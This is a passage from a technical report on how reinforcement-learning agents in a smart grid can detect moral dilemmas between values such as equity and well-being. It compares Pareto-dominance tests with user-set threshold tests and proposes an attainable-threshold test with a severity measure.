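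The test doesn't measure how good the options are, whatever margin is used. If two actions score (0.95, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.95), the agent needs a margin of 0.35 to avoid a flag. It needs the same margin if they score (0.35, 0) and (0, 0.35), even though a resident might accept either action in the first pair but neither in the second.

### Looking for small improvements

Both versions of the test can miss a better action that is not among the candidates. If the scores vary smoothly with the action, an agent can look for a better one by calculating how each score changes when it adjusts each amount slightly. A score's rates of change form its *gradient*, which points in the direction of fastest improvement. The values conflict at an action if no small adjustment improves every score.

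Research on training systems with several objectives has a precise condition for this. Those papers usually minimise costs, but the condition is the same for scores. As *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) explains, an action is *Pareto stationary* if there is no direction in which every objective improves. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) states the condition with weights λᵢ that are at least 0 and add up to 1. An action is Pareto stationary if some choice of these weights makes the gradients cancel out:

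λ₁∇Q₁ + λ₂∇Q₂ + … + λₘ∇Qₘ = 0,

where ∇Qᵢ is the gradient of the score for value i.

A single adjustable amount is enough to show how this works. Let a be the energy that a building draws from the local grid, from 0 to 1. Suppose equity is best served at 0.2 and well-being at 0.8:

Q₁(a) = 1 − (a − 0.2)² for equity,
Q₂(a) = 1 − (a − 0.8)² for well-being.

With only one amount, each gradient is an ordinary slope. The slopes are −2(a − 0.2) and −2(a − 0.8).

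| Energy drawn | Equity score | Well-being score | Equity slope | Well-being slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.96 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

Drawing more energy improves both scores below 0.2, and drawing less improves both above 0.8. Between 0.2 and 0.8, drawing more energy raises well-being but lowers equity, so every action in this range is a trade-off. The slopes of the two scores cancel at action a when the weight on equity is (0.8 − a)/0.6, which falls from 1 at a = 0.2 to 0 at a = 0.8.

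The example also shows that the number of actions on the front depends on how finely the agent divides its options, even when the conflict is the same. If the agent considers amounts in steps of 0.1, the front contains 7 of its 11 actions. With steps of 0.01 it contains 61 of 101, and with steps of 0.001, 601 of 1,001.

Hamada, Hayano and colleagues (2019), in *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems*, prove a general version of this result. It applies when each score has a single peak and curves downwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. An action is then undominated exactly when some weighted sum of the gradients is zero. Under a further condition, which rules out cases where all the values peak at the same action, the undominated actions form a continuous region. This region is shaped like a line segment for two values, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for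 four, though it may be curved. A designer should therefore expect trade-offs whenever values have different peaks, however close together the peaks are. If equity peaked at 0.49 and well-being at 0.51, every action between them would still be a trade-off, even though each scored above 0.999 on both values.

This makes Pareto stationarity a poor test for dilemmas. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes it as a necessary condition for an action to be undominated. Any good action an agent finds will therefore be stationary, except perhaps at the limits of what the building can do. The condition can hold even when the values don't conflict. If equity and well-being both peaked at 0.5, both slopes would be zero there, so the action would be stationary despite being best on both values.

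The agent also can't use the usual measure of stationarity to measure conflict. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA* uses the smallest squared length that a weighted average of the gradients can have. In the example, this is 0.16 at a = 0, where both values could still improve, and zero everywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. It shows how much room the agent has to improve an action on all the values, but it doesn't distinguish a balanced compromise from an extreme one.

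The gradients would be more useful for checking the agent's search before it asks the user. If a small change would improve every value, the agent should make that change instead of showing the user an inferior option. But when scores have several peaks, an action can be stationary because it is at the top of a low peak, even though a much larger change would improve every value. QSOM also stores its scores in a table, which has no gradients. The agent would have to estimate them by trying slightly different actions, and random variation in the rewards could easily hide small effects.

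Comparing actions helps the agent discard bad options. In the smart grid, the Pareto front removed an average of 29 of the 45 candidates without anyone having to weigh the values first. But the remaining actions show only that there is a trade-off. In the example, drawing 0.5 gives 0.91 on both values. The agent has no reason to ask a resident who requires at least 0.9 on each. A resident who requires 0.95 on each has no acceptable action, because equity reaches that level only when a is at most about 0.42, and well-being only when a is at least about 0.58. Only the second resident faces a dilemma, although the scores, the front and the gradients are the same for both.

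## Second test, no action meets every threshold

The two residents in the last example face options with the same scores and differ only in the minimum they require for each value. In the *threshold test*, a user sets such a minimum for each moral value, and the agent reports a dilemma when no available action meets every minimum.

The user needs a scale for setting a minimum, and the learned scores don't provide one. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* points out that a layperson who sees a score of 6 cannot tell whether it is good. Chaput therefore compares each score with a *theoretical score*, which is what the action would score if it always received the maximum reward.

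### Theoretical scores

The agent keeps its theoretical scores in a second table and updates both tables at every step. With a maximum reward of 1, the rule for the second table is:

Qᵗʰ(s, a) ← α[1 + γ max Qᵗʰ(s′, a′)] + (1 − α)Qᵗʰ(s, a)

This is the ordinary Q-learning rule with 1 in place of the reward the agent earned, and it is the same for every moral value.

*Learning behaviours*, the thesis chapter on QSOM, lists the settings that worked best in earlier experiments, including a learning rate of 0.6 and a discount factor, γ, of 0.9. Suppose every entry in the table starts at 0 and the agent updates them all equally often. With those settings, a theoretical score is 0.6 after one update, 4.6 after ten and 9.5 after fifty. It approaches but never passes the score for perfect behaviour, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 in this case.

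Dividing the actual score by the theoretical one gives a ratio between 0 and 1. In Chaput's example, an action that scores 6 when the theoretical score is 7 has a ratio of 0.86, which is quite good. If the agent trains for longer and the action still scores 6 when the theoretical score is 11, the ratio is only 0.55. (A theoretical score of 11 requires a discount factor above 0.9. QDSOM, a variant of QSOM, uses 0.95, which puts the limit at 20.)

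Chaput treats the ratio as independent of the length of training. This is exactly true if every action always earns the same reward. With a constant reward of 0.6, each score is 0.6 times its theoretical score after any number of updates. Otherwise it is only approximately true, because the two rules can use different next actions in their updates. Suppose an action has just earned a perfect reward of 1, and the agent can next take action X, which scores 4 out of a theoretical 4, or action Y, which scores 2 out of 5. The ordinary rule uses X's score, so its new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.6. The theoretical rule uses Y's theoretical score, so its estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5. The ratio of these estimates is 0.84, although neither the first action nor X has ever earned less than the maximum reward. The error disappears once all the theoretical scores are close to their limit.

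If both tables start at zero, the ratio for an action the agent has never tried is 0/0, which is undefined. The cautious choice is to treat such an action as unacceptable. An agent in a completely unfamiliar situation would then ask for help, whereas the no-dominance test would classify the situation as a harmless tie.

### From thresholds to dilemmas

The rest of the test takes three definitions:

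- The *ethical thresholds* are a list ζ of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each moral value.
- An action a is *acceptable* in situation s if Qᵢ(s, a) / Qᵢᵗʰ(s, a) ≥ ζᵢ for every value i.
- A situation is a *dilemma* if no available action is acceptable.

Tassella and colleagues give an example with thresholds of (0.8, 0.75), so the user requires at least 80% of the theoretical score on the first value and 75% on the second. An action scores (8.5, 8) against theoretical scores of (10, 10). Its ratios are 0.85 and 0.8, so the action is acceptable and the situation is not a dilemma, whatever the other actions score. A second user with thresholds of (0.8, 0.85) would reject the same action because its second ratio is too low, and would face a dilemma if every other action also missed at least one threshold.

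A situation is a dilemma if every action misses the threshold for at least one value. That value can differ between actions, so one may be too unfair and another too uncaring.

The thesis chapter gives two reasons for setting a separate threshold for each value. People care about the values to different degrees, so someone who is not an ecologist might accept a lower score on environmental sustainability than on inclusiveness. Some values are also harder to learn or have stricter judges, so the same threshold can be easy to reach on one value and very hard on another.

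The threshold test corrects the no-dominance test in both directions. The table treats the scores as ratios and sets both thresholds at 0.6.

| Available actions | No-dominance test | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.95) | Dilemma | No dilemma |
| (0.95, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.95) | Dilemma | No dilemma |
| (0.35, 0) and (0, 0.35) | Dilemma | Dilemma |
| (0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1) | No dilemma | Dilemma |

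In the last row, the agent asks for help even though the first action is better on both values, so the flag means that the options are poor, not necessarily that the values conflict.

Whether a situation counts as a dilemma now depends strongly on the user's thresholds, as an example with random scores shows. Suppose each of 45 actions has a ratio on each of four values, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is t on every value, an action meets all four with probability (1 − t)⁴, so the chance of a dilemma is [1 − (1 − t)⁴]⁴⁵.

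| Threshold on each value | Chance of a dilemma |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 93% |

The no-dominance test would classify nearly all these situations as dilemmas, whereas the threshold test can at least distinguish between some of them. The percentages don't apply to the smart grid, because real scores are neither independent nor evenly spread.

Under this test, dilemmas still become more likely as the number of values grows. With thresholds of 0.6, the chance of a dilemma rises from 31% for four values to 83% for six and over 99% for ten. Chaput expects a similar pattern, since conflicting values are harder to satisfy together when there are more of them. He asks how many values a system could have before it became too chaotic to use, and suggests trying six, eight or ten.

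### What the ratio measures

After enough training, the theoretical score is close to 1/(1 − γ) for every action, situation and value, so it doesn't show what the agent could achieve in a given situation. Tassella and colleagues describe theoretical scores as the "maximal attainable interests" of an action, but a building in a power cut has the same theoretical scores as one with plenty of energy. The ratio compares an action with a perfect reward at every step, which may be impossible, so a user can set a threshold that no action could reach.

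The ratio is also an average over time. If an action is followed by rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its ratio after long training is

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

With γ at 0.9, the immediate reward has a weight of 0.1, the next 0.09 and the one after that 0.081. The first seven steps make up about half of the total weight. An equity threshold of 0.8 therefore requires the agent to expect an average equity reward of at least 0.8, with nearer steps counting for more, but doesn't require the action itself to be 80% fair.

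Poor later rewards can make a good action fail a threshold, just as good later rewards can let a bad action meet one, as in the earlier example of a dignity violation. If an action earns a perfect 1 on equity now but leads to rewards of 0.75, its ratio is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775, which fails a threshold of 0.8.

If two actions lead to the same future, their ratios can differ by at most 0.1. When later rewards average 0.75, no action can reach 0.8, however fair it is now. When they average 0.9, even an action that earns 0 now has a ratio of 0.81. In such cases the result depends more on the building's prospects than on the agent's current choice. Some actions do change the future, for instance by emptying the battery, and the test should count that. But candidates' ratios can also differ by more than 0.1 because the exploration profiles assume different behaviour afterwards.

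A lower discount factor would give the present action more weight. With γ at 0.5, the immediate reward would make up half of the ratio, but the agent would mostly ignore an empty battery several hours later. A designer could instead use two thresholds for each value, one for the expected immediate reward and one for the long-run ratio. The agent would then have to learn the immediate rewards separately, and the user would have to set twice as many numbers.

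### Keeping rewards between 0 and 1

The ratio makes sense as a percentage only if every reward is between 0 and 1. The judges can guarantee this. Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, describes a judge that counts the arguments for and against the agent's behaviour that survive a debate:

reward = arguments for / (arguments for + arguments against)

Three arguments for and one against give a reward of 0.75.

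The equity formula in *Learning behaviours* rewards a building for the difference it makes to equality of comfort, and this reward does not stay within these limits. A building that lowers equality from 0.80 to 0.75 gets a reward of −0.05. If it gets that reward at every step, its ratio is negative and falls below even a threshold of 0%, which Tassella and colleagues intend to mean that the user accepts any action. A building that raised equality by 0.05 at every step would have a ratio of only 0.05, so it would fail almost any threshold a user was likely to choose.

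A designer can rescale such rewards before learning. If they run from −1 to 1, adding 1 and dividing by 2 puts them between 0 and 1, and the reward for having no effect on equity becomes 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 then means roughly "do not make things less equal", which a user could not guess from the percentage.

The judges' percentages also depend on how the designer writes the arguments. If the designer splits the one argument against the agent's behaviour into two, and both survive the debate, the reward for the same behaviour falls from 0.75 to 0.6. An agent that consistently behaves this way then no longer meets a threshold of 0.7. Pareto dominance would not be affected if the actions kept the same order. The threshold test also depends on the level of each score, so the meaning of "70%" has to stay fixed after the user chooses it.

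### Two versions that can disagree

Chaput and his co-authors published two versions of the test. In the thesis chapter, a situation is a dilemma if no action on the Pareto front is acceptable. The later paper by Chaput and colleagues and the paper by Tassella and colleagues instead require that no available action be acceptable.

The versions would always agree if every action had the same theoretical scores. Suppose an acceptable action is not on the front. Then some action on the front scores at least as well on every value. Dividing both actions' scores by the same numbers doesn't change this, so the action on the front is also acceptable.

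But each action has its own theoretical scores, and the Pareto front compares the scores before division. With a threshold of 0.8 on both values, the two versions can disagree:

| | Scores | Theoretical scores | Ratios | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | (6, 6) | (7, 7) | (0.86, 0.86) | Yes |
| Action B | (6.5, 6.5) | (11, 11) | (0.59, 0.59) | No |

B dominates A, so if these are the only actions, the front contains only B. The thesis version finds no acceptable action on the front and reports a dilemma. The later version also checks A, which is acceptable, so it reports no dilemma.

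The later version gives the better answer. A has earned most of the reward it could have earned, and B scores higher only because the agent has updated it more. Chaput's bootstrap phase reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the agent may have updated one exploration profile's scores for a situation much more often than another's. The thesis version looks for an acceptable action only on the front, while the later version looks among all actions, so the thesis version reports a dilemma whenever the later one does, and sometimes when the later one does not.

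The later version still uses the front to shorten the user's list of options. If the user in this example required 0.9 on both values, neither action would be acceptable and both versions would report a dilemma. The agent would then remove A from the list because B dominates it, and the user would see only B, which has a ratio of 0.59.

Comparing the actions by their ratios would correct both faults. A would dominate B, the versions would always agree, and the user would see A. But the correction makes no difference once training has brought all the theoretical scores close to their limit.

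### Accepting one combination or another

A user cannot express a preference such as "I would accept less comfort if the planet gained enough from it" with a single list of thresholds. Chaput and colleagues therefore let the user give several lists joined by "or". An action is acceptable if it meets every threshold on at least one list.

In their example, a user requires at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, but accepts 50% on well-being if ecology reaches 80%. This is written (0.6 ∧ 0.6) ∨ (0.8 ∧ 0.5), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In the slides for the paper, Chaput and colleagues apply it to an action with ratios of 9/10 for ecology and 5/10 for well-being. The action fails the first pair of thresholds because its well-being is below 0.6, but it meets the second, so it is acceptable.

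Lowering the thresholds on a single list would not have the same effect. The list would have to be (0.6, 0.5) to accept both combinations, and it would then also accept an action with ratios of exactly 0.6 and 0.5, which sacrifices well-being without any gain in ecology.

The combinations allow trade-offs between values only in steps. An action with ratios of 0.7 and 0.55 is halfway between the user's two minimum combinations but meets neither list, so a user who would accept it has to add a third. With enough lists, a user could describe almost any boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions, but each list for the smart grid requires four more numbers. Adding a list can only make more actions acceptable, so it can remove dilemmas but not create them.

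Combinations also let a user ignore a value in one case but not in another. The thesis chapter proposed them as a future improvement and gives the example (80% ∧ 75% ∧ 0% ∧ 0%) ∨ (60% ∧ 0% ∧ 90% ∧ 0%). The second value matters only in the first list, and the third value matters only in the second list. The fourth value has a threshold of 0% in both lists, so the agent would never report a dilemma because of it, and a user could easily write such a gap by accident. The chapter says the idea needs more research, both in moral philosophy and on whether people can use it.

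These lists of thresholds are the same in every situation. Someone who needs 80% on well-being in winter but would accept 50% in summer cannot join the two thresholds with "or", because the agent would then accept 50% in winter too. The contexts in Chaput's system record how a user settles a dilemma, and the system uses them only after the test has found one. A designer could attach a list of thresholds to each season, but this would add more settings.

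### Why thresholds need no exchange rate

Adding up weighted scores fixes how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a self-driving car whose passenger has recurrent back pain and is in no hurry. The passenger weights speed at 0.1, saving money at 0.5 and comfort at 0.4. As the car approaches a speed bump, braking scores (−0.4, 0.4, 2.1) on these values and accelerating scores (5, −0.2, −1). The weighted totals are 1 and 0, so the car brakes.

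These weights make one unit of comfort worth four units of speed. If accelerating scored 16 on speed instead of 5, its total would be 1.1 and the car would drive fast over the bump. The passenger may never have meant that enough speed could make up for the pain. A minimum of 0 on comfort would rule out accelerating whatever its speed score, and the passenger would not have to say how much speed comfort is worth.

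A compromise can also meet every threshold even though it would not rank first under any set of weights, such as the earlier action that scored (0.4, 0.4) when the alternatives scored (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The agent has to apply the thresholds to separate scores rather than build them into a single reward beforehand. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that merging rewards with a formula other than a weighted sum breaks the additivity that many learning methods rely on. In an example from Deschamps and colleagues, a delivery truck earns (1, 0) for serving client A and (0, 1) for serving client B, and its owner wants to neglect neither. If the designer reduces each reward to its minimum, every delivery earns 0 and the truck cannot learn anything. If the truck keeps the totals separate, one delivery to each client gives (1, 1), and the minimum is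 1.

However, the scores are expected values, so good outcomes can still make up for bad ones on the same moral value. An action that gives a well-being ratio of 1 on half the evenings and 0.6 on the other half averages 0.8, so it meets a threshold of 0.8 even though the resident is below that level half the time. Deschamps and colleagues distinguish preferences about the average outcome from preferences about each outcome, and Chaput's test can express only the first kind. *Thesis of Timon Deschamps*, LIRIS's summary of his recent doctoral work, calls the second kind especially difficult when outcomes cannot compensate for one another. Existing methods either give unstable results or need representations that grow exponentially with the number of objectives. The thesis proposes a method that scales only with the square of that number.

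### Trade-offs that the agent settles silently

When several actions are acceptable, the agent takes the one with the highest total. Suppose the thresholds for well-being and equity are both 0.6, and two actions have ratios of (0.95, 0.6) and (0.75, 0.75). Both are acceptable, so the agent does not ask. The totals are 1.55 and 1.5, so it takes the first action, which only just meets the equity threshold, even though the resident might have preferred the second.

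The total treats a gain of 0.1 on one value as exactly offsetting a loss of 0.1 on another. This step reintroduces the exchange rate between values that the thresholds avoided, and the designer, not the user, chose it.

Thresholds limit how far an acceptable action can fall short on either value. With both thresholds at 0.6, an acceptable action leaves the resident at most 0.4 worse off on equity than a perfect action would. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the possible loss to 0.3, but the agent will find fewer acceptable actions, so it will ask more often. With low thresholds, the agent behaves much like one that maximises the total and never asks.

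Instead of using the total, a designer could have the agent take the action whose smallest margin above a threshold is largest. In the example, the margins are (0.35, 0) and (0.15, 0.15), so the agent would take the second action. Favouring balance in this way is also a moral choice, though arguably closer to what a user who sets minimums wants.

The user could also choose the rule. To test the system without a panel of volunteers, Chaput proposed simulated users with simple rules for settling dilemmas. His "flexible ecologist" considers only actions that meet a minimum for well-being and picks the one that is best for the environment. If no action meets the minimum, this user disregards the environment and picks the most comfortable action. An agent could apply the first half of this rule when it chooses among acceptable actions. The user would then name one value to favour and still not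 have to set weights.

Another safeguard would be to log the steps at which the acceptable actions differed widely. A resident could review the log weekly and raise a threshold after seeing a choice they disliked. This would keep nights quiet, but the first few trade-offs would happen before the resident could review them.

### Dilemmas that depend on the user

Because residents set their own thresholds, the same situation can be a dilemma for one resident and not for another. Critics could object that this makes dilemmas a matter of taste. They could argue that if a shortage really puts comfort in conflict with fairness to the neighbours, the conflict exists whatever thresholds the residents choose. Yet under this test, a selfish resident could set the equity threshold to 0 and never face a dilemma about fairness again.

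Tassella and colleagues accept that users can disagree about whether a situation is a dilemma and consider this an advantage, because it puts the user "back in the loop". Chaput and colleagues add that humans are the "source of truth" for ethics. They argue that if one action is acceptable, the user has already approved it through the thresholds, so the agent may act alone. On this view, the test sorts decisions into those the user has delegated and those the user has kept. It does not determine which conflicts exist independently of the user.

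This answers the objection that the test gets the concept of a dilemma wrong, because it shows that the test has a different purpose. People routinely delegate within limits, and a shopper who tells a friend to spend up to £20 isn't making a false claim about the value of money. The reply works well for comfort and low bills, where the person who sets the threshold also bears most of the consequences.

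It works less well for equity. Even if ethics comes from humans, it need not come from the agent's owner alone. The neighbours have a stake in how much energy the building takes, but their thresholds govern only their own agents. Tassella and colleagues concede part of this point when they note that society finds some preferences unacceptable, such as a user's being satisfied with 0% on ecology. Deschamps and colleagues likewise warn that a user's preferences may conflict with norms the agent ought to follow. According to LIRIS's summary, the doctoral thesis concludes that agents which serve their users' values and preferences need further properties to be ethically aligned.

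One remedy is a minimum that the user can raise but not lower. If a neighbourhood association sets a minimum of 0.5 for equity and a resident sets 0, the agent uses 0.5. With combinations, the agent would apply the minimum to every list, because otherwise an action below the minimum could pass by meeting a list without it.

A shared minimum is not enough, however. When no action meets it, the agent reports a dilemma and asks the same selfish resident, who can choose the action that is worst for everyone else. To protect the neighbours, the agent would also have to remove actions that fall below the minimum whenever others are available, or ask somebody who represents the neighbours. The threshold test determines when the agent should stop and ask, but somebody still has to decide whom it should ask about each value.

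## Telling a conflict between values from a shortfall

Under the threshold test, a situation counts as a dilemma when no available action is good enough on every value. That can happen because the values conflict or because every option is poor. All scores from here on are ratios to the theoretical score, so they run from 0 to 1. Suppose a resident requires 0.8 on well-being and 0.75 on equity, and the agent's two actions score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1). Neither action reaches 0.75 on equity, so the situation counts as a dilemma. But the first action is better on both values, so once the agent removes the dominated action, the resident has only one action to choose when the agent asks.

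Now suppose the thresholds are the same but the agent has three actions, which score (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.6). The first action meets the threshold for well-being and the second meets the threshold for equity, but no action meets both, so somebody has to decide which value should give way. This is a conflict between values. The earlier case is a *shortfall*, because no action would meet the equity threshold even if the agent ignored well-being.

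The threshold test can't distinguish these cases because it has no equivalent of the "can do each" clause in the philosophers' definition. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* mentions that a goal may be "naturally infeasible" in a given situation, but its definition of a dilemma doesn't use this point.

### Lowering the thresholds to what is attainable

The repair below is original to this report, and nobody has tried it on the smart grid.

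Let xᵢ(a) be the score of action a on value i, and let ζᵢ be the user's threshold for that value. Let Mᵢ be the best score that any available action reaches on value i, so that the list of all the Mᵢ is the ideal point. The *attainable-threshold test* has two steps:

1. Lower each threshold, where necessary, to the best attainable score: tᵢ = min(ζᵢ, Mᵢ).
2. Report a conflict if no single action has xᵢ(a) ≥ tᵢ for every value i.

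The agent also reports a shortfall of ζᵢ − Mᵢ on every value whose original threshold was out of reach.

| | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best attainable scores | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Lowered thresholds | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.75) |
| Actions that meet both | (0.9, 0.2) | None |
| Conflict | No | Yes |
| Shortfall | 0.55 on equity | None |

A situation can contain both a conflict and a shortfall. If the two actions score (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), the lowered thresholds are (0.8, 0.4). Neither action meets both thresholds, so there is a conflict. There is also a shortfall of 0.35 on equity.

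When there is only a shortfall, the agent can act and tell the resident which standard it missed. This is useful because the resident may be able to do something the agent can't, such as turning off an appliance. The agent should also keep the original threshold for the next step, when conditions may have improved. Chaput worries that users who learn what the machine can achieve will lower their expectations to match, and an agent that overwrote their thresholds would be lowering those expectations for them.

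A stricter reading of "can do each" would drop an unattainable threshold instead of lowering it, since nobody is obligated to do the impossible. This can change which action the agent takes. Suppose the actions score (1, 0.15) and (0.8, 0.3), with the same thresholds as before. If the agent drops the equity threshold, both actions are acceptable, and it takes the first because its total is higher. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 rules that action out. Lowering therefore assumes that someone who can't meet a requirement in full should come as close as possible, as a debtor who can't repay everything should repay what they can. But coming close doesn't always help. If a fridge has to stay below a certain temperature to keep a medicine usable, and it can't, the designer should drop the threshold and alert the resident.

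Lowering thresholds needs more care when the user has given several lists of them joined by "or". In the example from Chaput and colleagues, a user requires 0.6 on both ecology and well-being but accepts 0.5 on well-being if ecology reaches 0.8. If the best attainable ecology score is 0.6, lowering turns the second list into 0.6 on ecology and 0.5 on well-being. The agent would then accept the lower well-being without the gain in ecology that the user required in exchange. To avoid this, the agent should lower thresholds only when every list contains one that is out of reach. Otherwise, it should use only the lists whose thresholds are all individually attainable.

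### How the new test relates to the earlier ones

We can also compute the same verdict by clipping each score at the user's threshold, so that action a has the clipped score min(ζᵢ, xᵢ(a)) on value i. The best clipped score on that value is min(ζᵢ, Mᵢ), which is the lowered threshold tᵢ. An action meets tᵢ exactly when its clipped score equals tᵢ, so it meets all the lowered thresholds exactly when its clipped score is best, or equal best, on every value. The attainable-threshold test is therefore the no-dominance test applied to clipped scores.

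The two extreme settings follow directly:

- With thresholds of 1, clipping changes nothing, because no ratio is above 1. The test gives the same verdict as the no-dominance test.
- With thresholds of 0, every score becomes 0 and all the actions tie. The test never reports a conflict.

The second result assumes that no score is negative, so a designer must first rescale any reward that can be negative, such as the equity formula. Between the extremes, raising a threshold can create a conflict but can't remove one, because the lowered threshold either rises or stays the same.

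The new test flags fewer situations than either of the old ones. Since tᵢ is never higher than ζᵢ or Mᵢ, any action that meets the user's thresholds or is best on every value also meets the lowered thresholds. Every conflict that the new test reports is therefore a dilemma under both old tests, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the two available actions score (0.85, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1), with thresholds of (0.8, 0.75). Neither action is best on both values and neither reaches 0.75 on equity, so both old tests report a dilemma. The lowered thresholds are (0.8, 0.3), which the first action meets, so the new test reports no conflict. A designer therefore can't get the same result by running the two old tests and asking only when both report a dilemma.

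However, when no action reaches a value's threshold, clipping does not change that value's scores, so tiny differences matter again even with the repair. If the actions score (0.9, 0.29) and (0.1, 0.3), the lowered thresholds are (0.8, 0.3), and the test classifies this as a conflict because of a difference of 0.01 in the second value. This could happen often with environmental sustainability, on which the agents' scores tend to be low.

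It also means that lowering the thresholds might not have helped in the trial where the agent flagged all 10,000 steps. If the thresholds were out of reach on all four values, the new test would have turned into the no-dominance test, which flags nearly everything. An agent therefore needs to know both whether there is a conflict and how large it is.

### Measuring the severity of a conflict

For each action, find its worst gap, which is the largest amount by which it misses a lowered threshold. The *severity* D is the smallest of these worst gaps:

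D = minₐ maxᵢ [tᵢ − xᵢ(a)]

D is above zero exactly when every action misses at least one lowered threshold, so a positive severity means that there is a conflict. For the three actions in the opening example, the lowered thresholds are (0.8, 0.75):

| Scores | Gap on well-being | Gap on equity | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| (0.3, 0.9) | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |

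The severity is 0.2. For (0.9, 0.29) and (0.1, 0.3), it is only 0.01, so an agent that ignored conflicts smaller than 0.05 would not ask about that case. With thresholds of 1, the severity equals the smallest margin at which the no-dominance test, using epsilon-dominance, does not flag the case.

Unlike the yes-or-no test, the measure counts a gap of 0.1 on equity as equal to a gap of 0.1 on well-being. Where that is wrong, a designer can multiply each gap by a weight. The weights would change the measured severity of a conflict but not whether there is one.

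In the example with one adjustable amount, equity scores highest when the building draws 0.2 from the local grid, and well-being scores highest when it draws 0.8. Each score can reach 1, so no threshold needs lowering. Drawing 0.5 gives 0.91 on both values, and any other amount gives less on one of them. If both thresholds are the same, the severity is the threshold minus 0.91.

| Threshold on each value | Most the building can draw for equity | Least it must draw for well-being | Severity |
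|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.516 | 0.484 | −0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.424 | 0.576 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

The resident who requires 0.9 has a narrow range of acceptable actions around 0.5. The one who requires 0.95 has no acceptable actions, but a compromise would come within 0.04 of meeting both standards.

Suppose a partial power cut then limits the building to drawing 0.3, which lowers the best attainable well-being score to 0.75. For the resident who requires 0.95, the lowered thresholds are 0.95 on equity and 0.75 on well-being. Drawing 0.3 meets both, scoring 0.99 on equity and 0.75 on well-being. The resident now has a shortfall of 0.2 on well-being but no conflict, because the power cut has removed the options that would have increased comfort but left the neighbours worse off. Under the original threshold test, the case counts as a dilemma both before and during the cut.

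### How far errors can shift the verdict

The agent calculates severity from learned scores, which may be wrong. Suppose every learned score is within ε of the true one. The error in D then has a simple limit:

1. The best attainable score Mᵢ is off by at most ε, because no score has moved up or down by more than that.
2. The lowered threshold tᵢ is off by at most ε, because the user's own threshold has no error.
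3. Each gap tᵢ − xᵢ(a) is off by at most 2ε, with up to ε from each term.
4. Taking the largest gap for each action, and then the smallest of those, can't make the error any bigger.

The calculated severity is therefore within 2ε of the true one, and the error can reach 2ε. Suppose two actions truly score (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.2), with thresholds of (0.8, 0.75). The true severity is 0. If the agent underestimates the first action's equity score by 0.05 and overestimates the second's by 0.05, it sees (0.9, 0.15) and (0.1, 0.25) and calculates a severity of 0.1.

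If every threshold is at least ε below the best estimated score on its value, the agent knows it doesn't need to lower any of them. Only xᵢ(a) is then uncertain, and the limit falls to ε. This applies to the two residents in the last table. With errors of up to 0.02, the true severity for the resident who requires 0.95 is between 0.02 and 0.06, so there is certainly a conflict. For the resident who requires 0.9, it is between −0.03 and 0.01, so the agent can't tell whether there is a conflict.

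In general, the agent should treat a severity between −2ε and 2ε as undecided. Every case of shortfall without conflict falls in this range. When a threshold is out of reach, no action can do better than the lowered threshold on that value, so D can't fall below zero. The agent can never be sure that such a case is free of conflict, because the true severity could be up to 2ε higher than the one it calculates. A designer could choose a tolerance of at least 2ε and have the agent ask only when the calculated severity is higher than that. Errors in the scores alone would then never cause a question, but they could hide a conflict whose severity is up to 2ε above the tolerance.

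The tolerance ε may have to be quite large. With 45 actions and four values, it has to cover the largest error among 180 scores. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest would typically be near 0.06, and the undecided range would run from −0.12 to 0.12. More training narrows this range slowly. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) studies a related problem where an agent may violate its constraints by at most ε. The number of samples it proves sufficient grows with 1/ε², so halving the permitted violation raises that number about fourfold.

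This limit on the error doesn't cover good actions that the agent has never found. In the example with one adjustable amount, an agent that can draw energy only in steps of 0.2 misses the compromise at 0.5. Its best options, 0.4 and 0.6, each score 0.84 on one value, so it calculates a severity of 0.06 for the resident who requires 0.9, even though the values don't conflict.

Missing actions can also hide a conflict, which could not happen under the original threshold test. In the opening example, the actions scored (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.1), which produced only a shortfall. If the agent discovers an action that scores (0.1, 0.9), the equity threshold returns to 0.75, and the resident has a real choice. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons why an agent may be unable to satisfy its constraints: imperfect learning and badly designed constraints.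 In its emergency braking example, extending training from 50 steps to 10,000 largely solved the problem. A large shortfall is therefore a reason to search for more actions before concluding that a standard cannot be met.

### Finding which values conflict

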